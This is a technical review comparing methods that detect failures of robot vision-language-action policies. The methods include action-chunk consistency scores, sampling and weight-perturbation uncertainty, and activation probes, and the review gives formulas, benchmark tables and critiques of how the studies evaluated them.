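ACC = (1/D) Σ_d (1/v_d) · (1/(H − R)) Σ_i |old_{R+i,d} − new_{i,d}|

D is the number of dimensions, in practice three, one for each coordinate of the gripper's position. v_d is the range that the overlapping part of the new chunk covers in dimension d, with a minimum so that it never reaches zero. Dividing by v_d makes a mismatch of one centimetre count for more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one.

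Suppose a chunk has six actions, the robot executes three before a new chunk arrives, and only one direction matters. If the old chunk planned positions of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 cm, the positions at 16, 18 and 20 cm remain.

| Plan | Positions (cm) | Mean difference from old plan | Range | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan, not yet executed | 16, 18, 20 | | | |
| New plan, still on course | 16.5, 18, 20.5 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.08 |
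| New plan, turning back | 15, 14, 13 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |

A good policy also corrects its course now and then, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score by adding 10% of the new value to 90% of the previous smoothed score. Starting from 0.08, one reversal raises the smoothed score to less than 0.3, and it takes seven such reversals in a row to push it above 1. At 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per cycle, that takes two to three and a half seconds, and the gripper may have knocked something over by then.

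### Several valid ways of doing a task

If demonstrators grasped the mushroom from the left as often as from the right, a policy may plan a left approach in one cycle and a right approach in the next. ACC then reports a large mismatch even though both plans would work. STAC avoids this by drawing many chunks in each cycle and comparing the two sets. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

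distance = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)], with k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β)

Here a and a′ are chunks from the old set and b and b′ from the new one, and k is close to 1 for similar chunks and close to 0 for very different ones. If half of the chunks go left in both cycles, each of the three averages is about 0.5 and the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If half of the old chunks but all of the new ones go left, the distance is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. STAC adds up these distances over the rollout and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit that 95% of successful rollouts stayed below.

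Agia and colleagues tested STAC on diffusion policies that they had trained separately for each task. In a simulated pushing task with many valid routes, it was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing scores 50%.) Using only the variance of the sampled actions to detect failures worked poorly there, because successful attempts also had high variance. In a simulated task in which two arms close a box, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successes. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, it caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. A version that compared individual chunks caught seven failures and raised two false alarms. This difference is too small to show whether the extra samples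 are needed.

Adding up distances favours the monitor in such tests, because failed attempts tend to run longer. The competing methods also used sums, so this doesn't explain why STAC beat them, but STAC's absolute figures may be too favourable. Agia and colleagues say the method is meant to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them.

STAC used 32 chunks per cycle for the box task and 256 for the two pushing tasks. Agia and colleagues call the computational overhead negligible because a graphics card can compute the chunks in parallel. But Seligmann and colleagues found that with VLA models, methods drawing 32 samples were too slow for real-time control even on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card, so they had to test them on recorded rollouts.

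### Monitors that need only one plan per cycle

ACC reuses chunks that the policy has already computed, so it costs almost nothing. VLA-FAIL combines it with a second score, LLMD, which measures how far the network's last-layer activations f lie from those on the training data:

LLMD = max over chunk positions of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations at that position in the chunk. Seligmann and colleagues always compute f from the same starting noise, so that it changes only with the observation. An alarm sounds if either score crosses its limit. Together the two scores lengthen a cycle from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 for X-VLA, a smaller VLA model. LLMD also requires one pass through the training data, which took about an hour.

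They tested the monitor with both policies on six real tasks, running about 80 rollouts per policy on each task. Blocks and Stack T need precision, the Cups demonstrations include several valid approaches, Kitchen and Drawer are long, and Mixer depends on the instruction. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for π0.5. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random one scores the share of attempts that failed. Because that share differs between rows, scores can only be compared within a row.

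| Task | STAC, 32 samples | ACC | LLMD | ACC and LLMD combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is robust across tasks, but their figures support this only weakly. Across both policies, ACC alone did better than the combination in five of the twelve cases, worse in four and equally well in three, and its average was about 0.03 higher. LLMD tends to raise the alarm earlier, and it helps when a policy repeats the same failed action in a loop. But its results can depend heavily on the starting noise. On Kitchen with π0.5, the 95% interval across three choices of noise ran from 0.41 to 0.82.

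Cups is the best test of the objection that valid alternatives look like disagreement. ACC scored almost the same as STAC there with both policies (0.60 and 0.61 for π0.5, 0.97 and 0.98 for X-VLA), so ignoring the alternatives did little harm. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that ACC benefits from comparing each new plan only with the one the arm is carrying out, while STAC also reacts to routes the robot never took. However, they gave STAC 32 samples, whereas Agia and colleagues had used 256 where several routes were valid. STAC's results also varied widely between policies in simulation on LIBERO-Plus, where it was almost perfect with X-VLA but averaged only 0.45 with π0.5, compared with 0.75 for ACC.

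*ActProbe* (2026) also uses one plan per cycle. It calculates the size of the movements from the latest chunk and their consistency from the overlap between the last two chunks. A small recurrent network then turns these signals into a failure score. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), who use similar signals as approximate training labels in *FailureSpot*, note that this avoids repeated sampling. But unlike STAC and VLA-FAIL, ActProbe needs recordings of failures for training.

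OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so ActProbe has no overlapping plans to compare and instead uses the change from one action to the next. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) retrained ActProbe on 1,400 simulated OpenVLA rollouts under seven kinds of distribution shift and tested it on tasks left out of training. The paper's own predictor did better, with an AUROC of 85.0% after 60 actions. Without the policy's internal activations, it still reached 79.1% from the type of shift and simple statistics, such as the size of the movements and how often the gripper command switched. Every attempt was scored after the same number of actions, so the longer running time of failed attempts did not affect their scores.

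ActProbe's alarms often seem to come late. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved the failure onset two seconds later without retraining anything, ActProbe's area under the early-detection curve rose by 2 to 11 percentage points in all five settings with results. Some of its alarms therefore came in the two seconds after the original onset.

### Different answers to the same scene

When a robot executes a whole chunk of actions before planning again, successive plans have no overlap to compare. A monitor can still draw several chunks for the current scene and measure how much they differ. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes FIPER as combining such a measure with a novelty test. The measure, action conditional entropy (ACE), divides space into cells and calculates the entropy of the gripper positions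 across the sampled chunks. The novelty test, random network distillation (RND), trains a small network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on observations from successful rollouts. A large error indicates an unfamiliar observation.

Suppose four of eight chunks send the gripper to a cell on the left and four to a cell on the right. The entropy at that moment is 0.69, whether both approaches would work or neither would. *LM-X* argues more generally that differences between samples can't be used to tell several valid behaviours from unpredictable control. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They compared uncertainty in the opening scene with the success rate on each LIBERO-10 task. Higher ACE went with lower success for two policies but with higher success for the third.

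RND has the opposite weakness. It can raise false alarms, because an unfamiliar scene need not lead to failure. When Römer and colleagues tested it on altered scenes, only 54% of successful attempts passed without an alarm. Lee and Har compared five methods on a real robot arm that had trained on a green cup and then had to pick up a black one. RND did best, with an AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 71.6% for ACE. In their simulations, ACE did better than RND, averaging 84.3% compared with 73.6%. Neither of their comparisons tested FIPER's combination of the two methods.

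### Asking slightly different models

Differences among plans sampled from one model mostly reflect how many options it has learned. The monitor should detect gaps in the model's knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, better by comparing different models trained on the same data. If all of them learned that the robot can approach the mushroom from the left or the right, they should produce the same plan when they start from the same noise. Their plans are more likely to differ in situations where the training data didn't determine what the robot should do.

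Römer and colleagues fine-tune the policy twice on the same data in a different order. The first copy generates a chunk from noise as usual, and at each stage both copies compute the direction in which they would change it. The monitor adds up the squared differences between these directions, then repeats the process with the copies swapped. The method, velocity-field disagreement, rests on a formula for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

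KL(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ τ/(1 − τ) · E‖v₁(A(τ)) − v₂(A(τ))‖² dτ

The factor τ/(1 − τ) is 0 for pure noise, 1 halfway through and 9 at the last of ten steps, so disagreement over the nearly finished movement gets the most weight. The formula is exact for ideal velocity fields under certain conditions and approximate for trained networks.

Using limits set only from successful rollouts, the method averaged a balanced accuracy of 72% across two simulated settings and one real one, eight percentage points above the best competitor. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful attempts. Its average fell to 60% on a measure that also rewards early alarms. In the real-robot tests, Römer and colleagues placed unfamiliar objects in the background and also measured how much computation lighter and heavier versions of the method needed.

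| Models compared | Stages compared | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Extra time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four copies | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| two copies | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
| two copies | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
| two copies | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| original and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

A cycle took about 170 milliseconds without the monitor, so using four copies more than doubles that time. The last version is attractive because it only adds random noise to the policy's weights and needs no second round of training. It still scored 14 to 25 points higher than STAC and ACE, which puts both close to chance in this test.

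Lee and Har also perturb the weights, but compare the finished chunks. To each selected weight matrix W they add a random matrix of low rank:

W′ = W + (σ/√d) · A Bᵀ

A and B contain random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and σ sets the strength of the alteration. The monitor runs the original model and four altered copies from the same noise and averages the variance of their actions. The arm follows the original model. On 6,000 rollouts of LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changed positions, surroundings and objects, the method had an average AUROC of 86.6%. Applying the same variance calculation to five ordinary samples gave 81.4%.

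That comparison isolates the benefit of varying the weights, which raised the AUROC in all 12 suites. The formula applied to the samples also matters. ACE used the same five ordinary samples, averaged 84.3% and beat the perturbation method in six of the 12 suites. An engineer who already draws several chunks can therefore get more than half the improvement that varying the weights gives by changing the formula instead.

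Lee and Har give no running time but acknowledge that the extra passes add computation. They alter the large vision-language part of π0.5, so the monitor has to run that part again for each copy, whereas ordinary samples can share its output. Using two models instead of five still gave 85.2% and would avoid most of the extra computation.

They describe the method as training-free, but it needs failures for tuning, and they chose σ using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts. The best σ was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 40%, worse than chance. With the black cup, the tuned monitor reached 86.2%, behind RND but ahead of ordinary sampling at 80.3%, though that test had only 20 failures. None of the studies compares ACC, velocity-field disagreement and weight perturbation on the same rollouts.

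### Plans that agree on the wrong action

A policy can also fail without changing its plan. When the unadapted OpenVLA made much the same motion whatever was in front of it, a consistency check had little to detect in its successive commands. Agia and colleagues measured this weakness by testing STAC in conditions where the policies mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or drifting off. STAC caught only 44% of these failures. Their full monitor, Sentinel, adds a vision-language model that analyzes video of the attempt. This raised the share caught to 93% and the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The video model (GPT-4o) took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be acceptable for a stalled arm but not for one about to tip over a glass.

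LLMD can catch some failures in which the planned actions are consistent, because activations can be unfamiliar even when the robot's movement isn't erratic. But Seligmann and colleagues concede that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction if its activations also look normal.

Comparing several models catches only some failures, because copies with the same training can share the same mistake. In one of Lee and Har's simulated attempts, the policy grasped a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had been in training, although the plate had moved. The altered copies disagreed enough to trigger an alarm before the failure. But when the objects in the Object suite changed position, the policy failed in 79% of attempts. The AUROC for detecting these failures was 64.0% with the altered copies and 48.4% with ordinary samples.

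## Reading failure from the model's internal activations

A consistency check has little to detect when a policy carries an empty gripper smoothly to the plate. But the network has processed images of the mushroom lying on the table, so its internal activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, may differ from those in a successful attempt. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, can learn this difference without changing the model.

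### From recorded attempts to a failure score

*SAFE* sets out a procedure that several later papers adopt or use for comparison:

1. Run the policy on several tasks with its weights frozen, and save the last layer's activations in every control cycle. From these numbers the model computes its token probabilities or, in π0, the flow-matching direction v.
2. Reduce the activations to one vector e_t per cycle. OpenVLA produces a vector for every token, and π0 produces one for every planned action at every flow-matching step. The simplest options are to keep the first, keep the last or take the average.
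3. Label each rollout y = 1 if it failed and y = 0 if it succeeded. Nobody has to mark when the failure began.
4. Train a small network to turn the vectors into a failure score.

The network comes in two versions. The first scores each cycle separately and adds up the results:

s_t = Σ_{τ≤t} σ(g(e_τ))

Here g is a network with two layers and σ maps its output to a number between 0 and 1. If the first four cycles score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the failure score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, 1.2 and 2.1. Training pushes the score of a failed rollout up towards its maximum, t, and that of a successful rollout down towards zero:

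loss = Σ_i [y_i Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y_i) Σ_t s_t]

The second version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the vectors in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones:

s_t = σ(LSTM(e_1, …, e_t))

loss = −Σ_i Σ_t [y_i log s_t + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_t)]

(The paper omits the minus sign, but without it training would reward wrong answers.) Podolinsky and colleagues point out that both versions treat every step of a failed rollout as a failure.

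The first loss also gives early steps far more weight than late ones. Each step counts in its own running total and in every later one, so in a rollout of 100 steps, the first step has 100 times the weight of the last. The probe therefore learns mostly from the beginnings of rollouts, when often nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Results on simulated tasks

*SAFE* tested both versions with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on the LIBERO-10 suite, holding three of the ten tasks out of training. It also tested both versions with an independent reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robot setups, holding out one of four tasks per robot. It did not use the held-out tasks to choose the settings. The table shows the AUROC on these tasks, averaged over three random splits.

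| Monitor | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0 copy, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, summed scores | 73.5% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 84.8% | 78.0% |
| Probe, recurrent | 72.5% | 84.5% | 71.1% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Distance to recorded activations | 69.5% | 84.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 73.9% |
| Variance of ten sampled plans | 65.4% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
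| STAC with ten samples | n/a | 85.3% | 47.9% | 62.2% | 65.1% |
| Least probable token | 53.8% | 69.4% | n/a | n/a | 61.6% |

The table supports reading activations in general better than it supports any particular way of doing it. The probe, a trained network, leads its best competitor 78.0% to 73.9%, but the competitor also reads activations and uses the same labels. It stores the vectors from the training rollouts and checks whether a new vector is closer to the failures or to the successes. On the three LIBERO columns alone, the summing probe averages 75.7% and this lookup 74.8%. Nearly all of the overall difference comes from SimplerEnv, where the standard deviation between splits was 8 to 12 percentage points.

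Probes also run quickly, adding less than a millisecond per cycle, or under 1% of the policy's own computing time. Sampling ten plans, by contrast, slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2.

### Does running longer make a failure look worse?

The summing version adds a positive number in every cycle, so its score can only rise. Suppose a probe always outputs 0.3. With OpenVLA, a success after 250 steps would end with a score of 75, while a failure that ran to the 520-step limit would end with 156. If every success ended before the limit and every failure ran to it, the AUROC would be 100% purely because failures last longer.

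For the comparison above, *SAFE* therefore cuts each task's LIBERO rollouts to equal length, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues do. In SimplerEnv and on the real robot, all rollouts of a task already run for the same time, whether or not the robot succeeds. Differences in rollout length therefore do not inflate these AUROC figures.

Fixed running times may favour the probe in another way. If the robot closes a door in half the allotted time, the probe scores images of a closed door for the other half. In the real-robot examples, the score stops rising once the task is complete. Because the AUROC uses the highest score in the whole rollout, a probe can raise it partly by recognising finished tasks, which is easier than predicting failures. This may contribute to the high figures in SimplerEnv.

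### Learning from successes alone

Recording failures takes time, and some of them break things. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained monitors on successful demonstrations only. Their system, FAIL-Detect, treats anything sufficiently unlike a success as a likely failure. Its most consistent score, logpZO, comes from a flow model that learns to turn observations O from successful attempts into random noise Z. The score is the squared length of Z:

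score = ‖Z(O)‖², where p(Z) ∝ exp(−‖Z‖²/2) for familiar observations

An unfamiliar observation tends to produce a Z that would be unlikely as noise, so the observation gets a high score. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 samples.

The policies in these tests were small diffusion and flow-matching models, each trained for one task. The monitor used their observations and planned actions rather than a VLA model's activations. FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Those averages use whichever score did best in each case, so an engineer who has to choose a score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

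On the real robot, most of the scores raised too many false alarms when the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, in some cases flagging nearly all the successful attempts. Xu and colleagues got better results by setting the threshold from successes under the new conditions, but this requires collecting those successes first. They also note that the flagged successes were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

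Novelty scores work less well for VLA models, which are meant to handle unfamiliar tasks. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied logpZO to the activations of π0.5 on six simulated tasks. Its AUROC was 90.4% when it was trained on all six, but only 63.4% on tasks left out of training. The AUROC of the summing probe from *SAFE*, which was trained on failures as well as successes, fell only from 93.0% to 89.6%.

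Their own method also needs only successes, but it estimates progress instead of novelty. A linear probe, w·z + b, learns to read from the activations z what share of the task remains. The score compares this estimate with the share that would remain in an average successful attempt:

score = (estimated share remaining) − (1 − t/μ)

μ is the average length of a successful attempt. If successes take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain after 60 steps. If the probe reads 70% because the object is still on the table, the score is 0.3. On six real tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 78%.

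This should work well for a robot that stalls, but it also penalises slow, successful attempts because the score rises with elapsed time even if the estimate stays the same. The empty gripper moving towards the plate is harder to detect. If the activations mainly reflect the arm's movement, the task appears to be on schedule, and only a probe that detects that the mushroom is missing would raise the score.

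### How much accuracy is lost on new tasks

*SAFE* also tested a real Franka arm running π0-FAST on 13 tasks, including closing a door, unfolding a cloth and pressing a button. Each task had 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts. The study held out three tasks at a time and averaged the results over five splits. The table compares these results with the simulated ones. All rows except the last are for the summing probe, and the two VLABench rows come from Bhardwaj and colleagues.

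| Policy and setting | Tasks in the training data | New tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7% | 73.5% | +0.8 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5% | 73.3% | −0.2 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1% | 80.4% | −9.6 |
| π0 copy, SimplerEnv | 89.5% | 84.8% | −4.7 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka | 86.8% | 64.2% | −22.6 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 93.0% | 89.6% | −3.4 |
| π0.5, VLABench, logpZO | 90.4% | 63.4% | −27.0 |

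On new tasks in simulation, a probe trained on both successful and failed attempts loses up to ten points, and often much less. On the real arm it loses 23 points, and in about a third of comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt, it gives the successful one the higher failure score. This was still the best result of any method in that test. The real tasks are more representative of deployment, so engineers should plan around the real-arm result until better evidence appears.

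The probe may transfer to new tasks because it only has to recognise activations that failures at different tasks have in common. *SAFE* used t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a flat map, to plot the activations of π0-FAST on LIBERO-10. Failed attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". In one example, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

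However, the zone does not appear everywhere. On LIBERO, π0 and π0-FAST mostly failed in the same way, with unstable actions that moved the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. Such failures would probably produce similar activations whatever the task. OpenVLA tended to freeze or tremble, and its failures formed many small clusters. On the real Franka, successes and failures did not separate visibly, and *SAFE* suggests that more varied tasks lead to more varied failures. Failing to unfold a cloth, for example, may have little in common with missing a button.

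The probe sometimes also responds to the starting situation. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, after the first step it had flagged 40% of the failures, before the arm could have made much of a mistake. A prediction this early can help decide whether to attempt the task, but it must depend on the task or the opening scene. This is expected, because the loss gives the first steps the most weight. Such early predictions do not show that the probe would detect a later mistake.

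### Familiar tasks under changed conditions

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA on five familiar LIBERO-10 tasks with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe on a middle layer to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed rollouts, the probe ranked these steps above earlier ones with an AUROC of 97.2%. When the image was shifted sideways instead of covered, the same probe's AUROC was only 68.9%.

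The first figure is too optimistic as an estimate for new attempts, because the training and test rollouts shared tasks, starting positions and random seed, as Mahato and Ren acknowledge. The second probably is too, for the same reason. A probe that can recognize failure behind a black rectangle still needs to recognize it in other conditions.

An obvious remedy is to train on more varied conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) add contrast sets, which are rollouts with small changes that leave the goal the same, such as an extra object on the table or a reworded instruction. They run the policy again under each change and use the new rollouts to train the SAFE probe and set its threshold. The table gives the F1 score on strongly altered test conditions, averaged over nine threshold settings.

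| Policy | Always predicting failure | SAFE probe | With contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Contrast sets help in all four cases, but on the real robot with π0, an alarm that always sounds would still score higher. Even at the most sensitive of the nine settings, the improved probe reached only 0.67. It was trained on only 44 ordinary and 32 altered rollouts. A probe trained in simulation, with only its threshold set on real rollouts, scored slightly higher than one built entirely from real data (0.52 compared with 0.48).

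When Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes such as different lighting and table textures to the extra objects and rewordings, the results were generally worse. They concede that performance may still drop under changes that the contrast sets do not cover.

VLA-Scope, by Zhu and colleagues, first identifies the kind of change the robot faces. One classifier decides from the opening image and instruction whether the situation is unusual, and another assigns it to one of seven types, with 91% accuracy. The type alone doesn't determine whether the robot will fail, since failure rates ranged from 27.5% for changed layouts to 77.5% for moved cameras. To predict failure, a logistic regression therefore combines the type with movement statistics and a running average of the policy's activations, compressed to 32 numbers.

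On held-out tasks, VLA-Scope reached an AUROC of 85.0% after 60 actions, compared with 80.6% for the summing SAFE probe. Removing the movement statistics lowered VLA-Scope's AUROC by one and a half points, while removing the activations lowered it by six. However, the held-out tasks were similar to the training tasks, because all ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial, the suite used here, involve putting a black bowl on a plate and differ mainly in where the bowl starts.

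An AUROC of 85% also does not show how often the alarm would interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. At the 60th action, 12.5% of the eventual successes had a score above 0.5. But 50.7% had exceeded 0.5 at least once by then, so a robot that stopped the first time this happened would have interrupted about half of its successful attempts (and caught 83.5% of the failures). Mahato and Ren found a similar problem. Their best probe raised 3.3 separate warnings per attempt with unaltered images, though some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43% of such attempts in their main test.

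### Does the policy know that it is failing?

In one example in *SAFE*, OpenVLA misses a grasp but continues with the placing motion, while the probe's score rises past the threshold. The policy's activations therefore contained enough information to reveal the failure. Whether this counts as introspection depends partly on whether one considers the probe part of the robot.

If the probe counts as part of the robot, the case for calling this introspection is fairly good. The signal comes from the robot's own processing, without an additional camera or a second large model. A person might likewise notice a slip through a different part of the brain from the one that moves the hand. Small and even linear probes work, which suggests that the policy already represents the relevant information in a largely accessible form. In simulation, the probes also recognise failures in tasks for which they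 had no labels, so they can't simply have memorised scenes.

One argument for calling this outside monitoring is that people told the probe which attempts had failed, while the policy never learned this distinction. A blood test can similarly reveal an infection that the patient doesn't know about. The policy also has to represent the scene to act in it. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite earlier work that decoded the gripper's position, the state of objects and the phase of the task from VLA activations. If the activations show that the gripper is over the plate and the mushroom is on the table, a probe can infer failure even if the policy never represents failure itself.

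Their comparison of novelty scores gives this objection some support. A score based on image features from DINO, a general vision model that does not control the robot, had an AUROC of 88.1% on familiar tasks and 66.7% on new ones. The closely related logpZO score, based on the policy's activations, had 90.4% and 63.4%. The policy's activations were therefore hardly more useful than DINO's image features for detecting novelty. This may not hold for probes trained on failures, which did much better on new tasks.

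The current evidence therefore suggests that a robot equipped with a probe can sometimes detect that it is failing, but it does not show that the policy itself can. Mahato and Ren also note that information may be easy to decode from a network even if the network does not use it. They recorded activations but did not change them.

Two experiments would help settle the question. The first would test whether the activations contain information specific to the policy. Researchers would record attempts by policies A and B, pass all the images and instructions through both networks, and train probes of the same design to predict each policy's failures from each network's activations. If each policy's own activations predict its failures better than the other policy's activations do, they contain information about that policy's abilities. If both sets of activations predict equally well, the probes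 are probably just detecting how difficult the scene is.

The other experiment would test whether the policy uses the information. If u is the direction in the activations h that the probe reads, scaled to length 1, researchers can remove it while the robot is running:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Researchers would keep removing directions from the activations until no linear probe could recover the coming failure, and would remove the same number of random directions as a control. They would have to do this in a middle layer, where the information would otherwise still be available to later layers. The policy must also sometimes retry a missed grasp, because a policy that never recovers has no behaviour that could reveal knowledge of the coming failure.

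If the robot then retries less often but otherwise works normally, the policy was using its own signs of failure. If nothing changes, the information the probe reads was present but had no detectable influence on the robot's actions. A general decline in performance would be ambiguous, because the removed directions might also have encoded the mushroom's location.

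## Labelling failures so that the warning comes in time

The labels on a monitor's training rollouts determine whether it learns to detect failures or anticipate them. A monitor trained on the steps after a mistake learns to detect failure, for example by recognising that a mushroom has rolled off the table. Anticipating failure is harder, because the monitor's score has to rise while the gripper is still moving towards the object. Most of the probes described so far learned from one label per rollout.

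### A good score with a late alarm

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, measured how far alarms lie from the failure onset. They had GPT-5.2 mark the onset in videos of failed LIBERO-10 rollouts and compared it with each monitor's first alarm. For OpenVLA, the onset came on average 40% of the way through. A failed attempt in this suite runs for 520 steps, or 26 seconds, so a typical one on a new task looks like this (the times combine averages and describe no single recording):

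| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The arm starts to move and everything looks normal |
| 9.9 s | Hide-and-Seek, the monitor that Park and colleagues built, raises an alarm |
| 10.4 s | Failure onset |
| 17.5 s | The summing SAFE probe raises an alarm |
| 26 s | The simulator stops the attempt |

The SAFE alarm comes seven seconds late, which is long enough for a stuck arm to do damage. Park and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy in a way that ignores this delay, as AUROC does. An alarm at any point before the end of the attempt counts as a successful detection, and the SAFE probe reached 77.5% on these tasks. Failed attempts also continue for another 15 seconds after the failure begins, which gives the monitor extra time to detect it.

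Part of the delay probably occurs because this probe adds up its scores, and the total for a failing attempt takes time to differ clearly from the totals for successful ones.

### What a whole-rollout label teaches

As in the example of the dropped cup, a whole-rollout label marks the good early steps of a failed attempt as failures, while the same steps in a successful attempt count as successes. If 40 of 100 attempts fail and all of them begin in the same way, the average training loss for an opening step with score s is:

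loss = −0.4 log s − 0.6 log(1 − s)

The training loss is smallest at s = 0.4, so the monitor learns to give a flawless opening a failure score of 0.4. With only a few dozen rollouts, it may also learn accidental differences between the openings, such as where a mug stood. Ma and colleagues argue that this noise blurs the boundary between normal and failing behaviour.

However, 0.4 is also the correct forecast, because at that moment the attempt has a 40% chance of failing. The label is correct for a monitor meant to predict whether the attempt will fail, but wrong for one meant to detect whether something has already gone wrong. Much of the disagreement about labelling is about which of these the monitor should do.

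How much harm whole-rollout labels do depends heavily on how the network uses them. When Park and colleagues retrained their monitor with these labels, its balanced accuracy fell by 19.4 percentage points for OpenVLA and 18.6 for π0. But the summing SAFE probe, which also uses whole-rollout labels, was only about 4 and 5 points behind their full method.

### Labelling every step

Ma and colleagues ran π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA 500 times each on LIBERO-10 and inspected the rollouts frame by frame. They marked the moment when the robot first clearly deviated from its task, for instance by missing the object or getting stuck. If the attempt failed, they labelled every later step as failing. If the robot recovered and completed the task, they labelled only the steps between the deviation and the recovery as failing. A successful rollout can therefore contain failing steps, which a single label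 per rollout would miss.

Karli and colleagues had already found that step labels bring earlier alarms than episode labels but take much longer to produce. FailureSpot, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, tries to reduce this cost in two stages. It first trains a small network on approximate labels, or pseudo-labels, which it computes from the policy's planned actions:

s_t = [c_t + E(c)_t] + η₁[r_t + E(r)_t] + η₂[q_t + E(q)_t]

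Here c is the mismatch between successive plans, r is the average size of all the actions in a chunk, and q is the average size of those the robot executes. E is a running average that keeps 80% of its previous value at each step, and η₁ and η₂ are weights. The method rescales the result between 0 and 1. It is meant to detect when the arm freezes or moves erratically, or when its plans keep changing.

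The network then scores the unlabelled training rollouts, and FailureSpot averages the entropy of the failure probability over each rollout's steps. The average is highest when the probabilities stay close to 0.5. People label the rollouts with the highest averages, and the network continues training on those. The labelling budget was 15% of the rollouts from three tasks, or at most 22 rollouts per policy.

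The table shows how much each stage contributes to the version that scores every step separately. The figures are AUROCs for individual steps instead of whole rollouts, averaged over seen and unseen tasks.

| Policy | Typical failure | Pseudo-labels only | Plus human labels on random rollouts | Plus human labels on uncertain rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | repeated failed grasps | 33.7% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
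| π0-FAST | wide swings | 71.1% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenVLA | standing still | 57.1% | 60.5% | 68.8% |

With π0, the pseudo-labels alone are worse than chance. The formula may explain this. A frozen arm makes small movements, so it gets a low pseudo-label if the weights are positive, even though Ma and colleagues list freezing among the failures they want to catch. Repeated grasps may also get low pseudo-labels because they look consistent from one plan to the next. Only π0-FAST tends to fail with the large, erratic movements that get high pseudo-labels. Most of the improvement comes from the human labels, and choosing the right rollouts adds 8 to 13 points over choosing at random.

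The benefit on the seven tasks outside the training data depends on the policy. The next table compares the better of FailureSpot's two versions with the best competing monitor in each case.

| Policy | Per step, FailureSpot | Per step, best other | Per rollout, FailureSpot | Per rollout, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.5% | 76.6% | 81.8% | 69.5% |
| π0-FAST | 85.8% | 83.9% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
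| OpenVLA | 66.5% | 67.7% | 56.1% | 58.5% |

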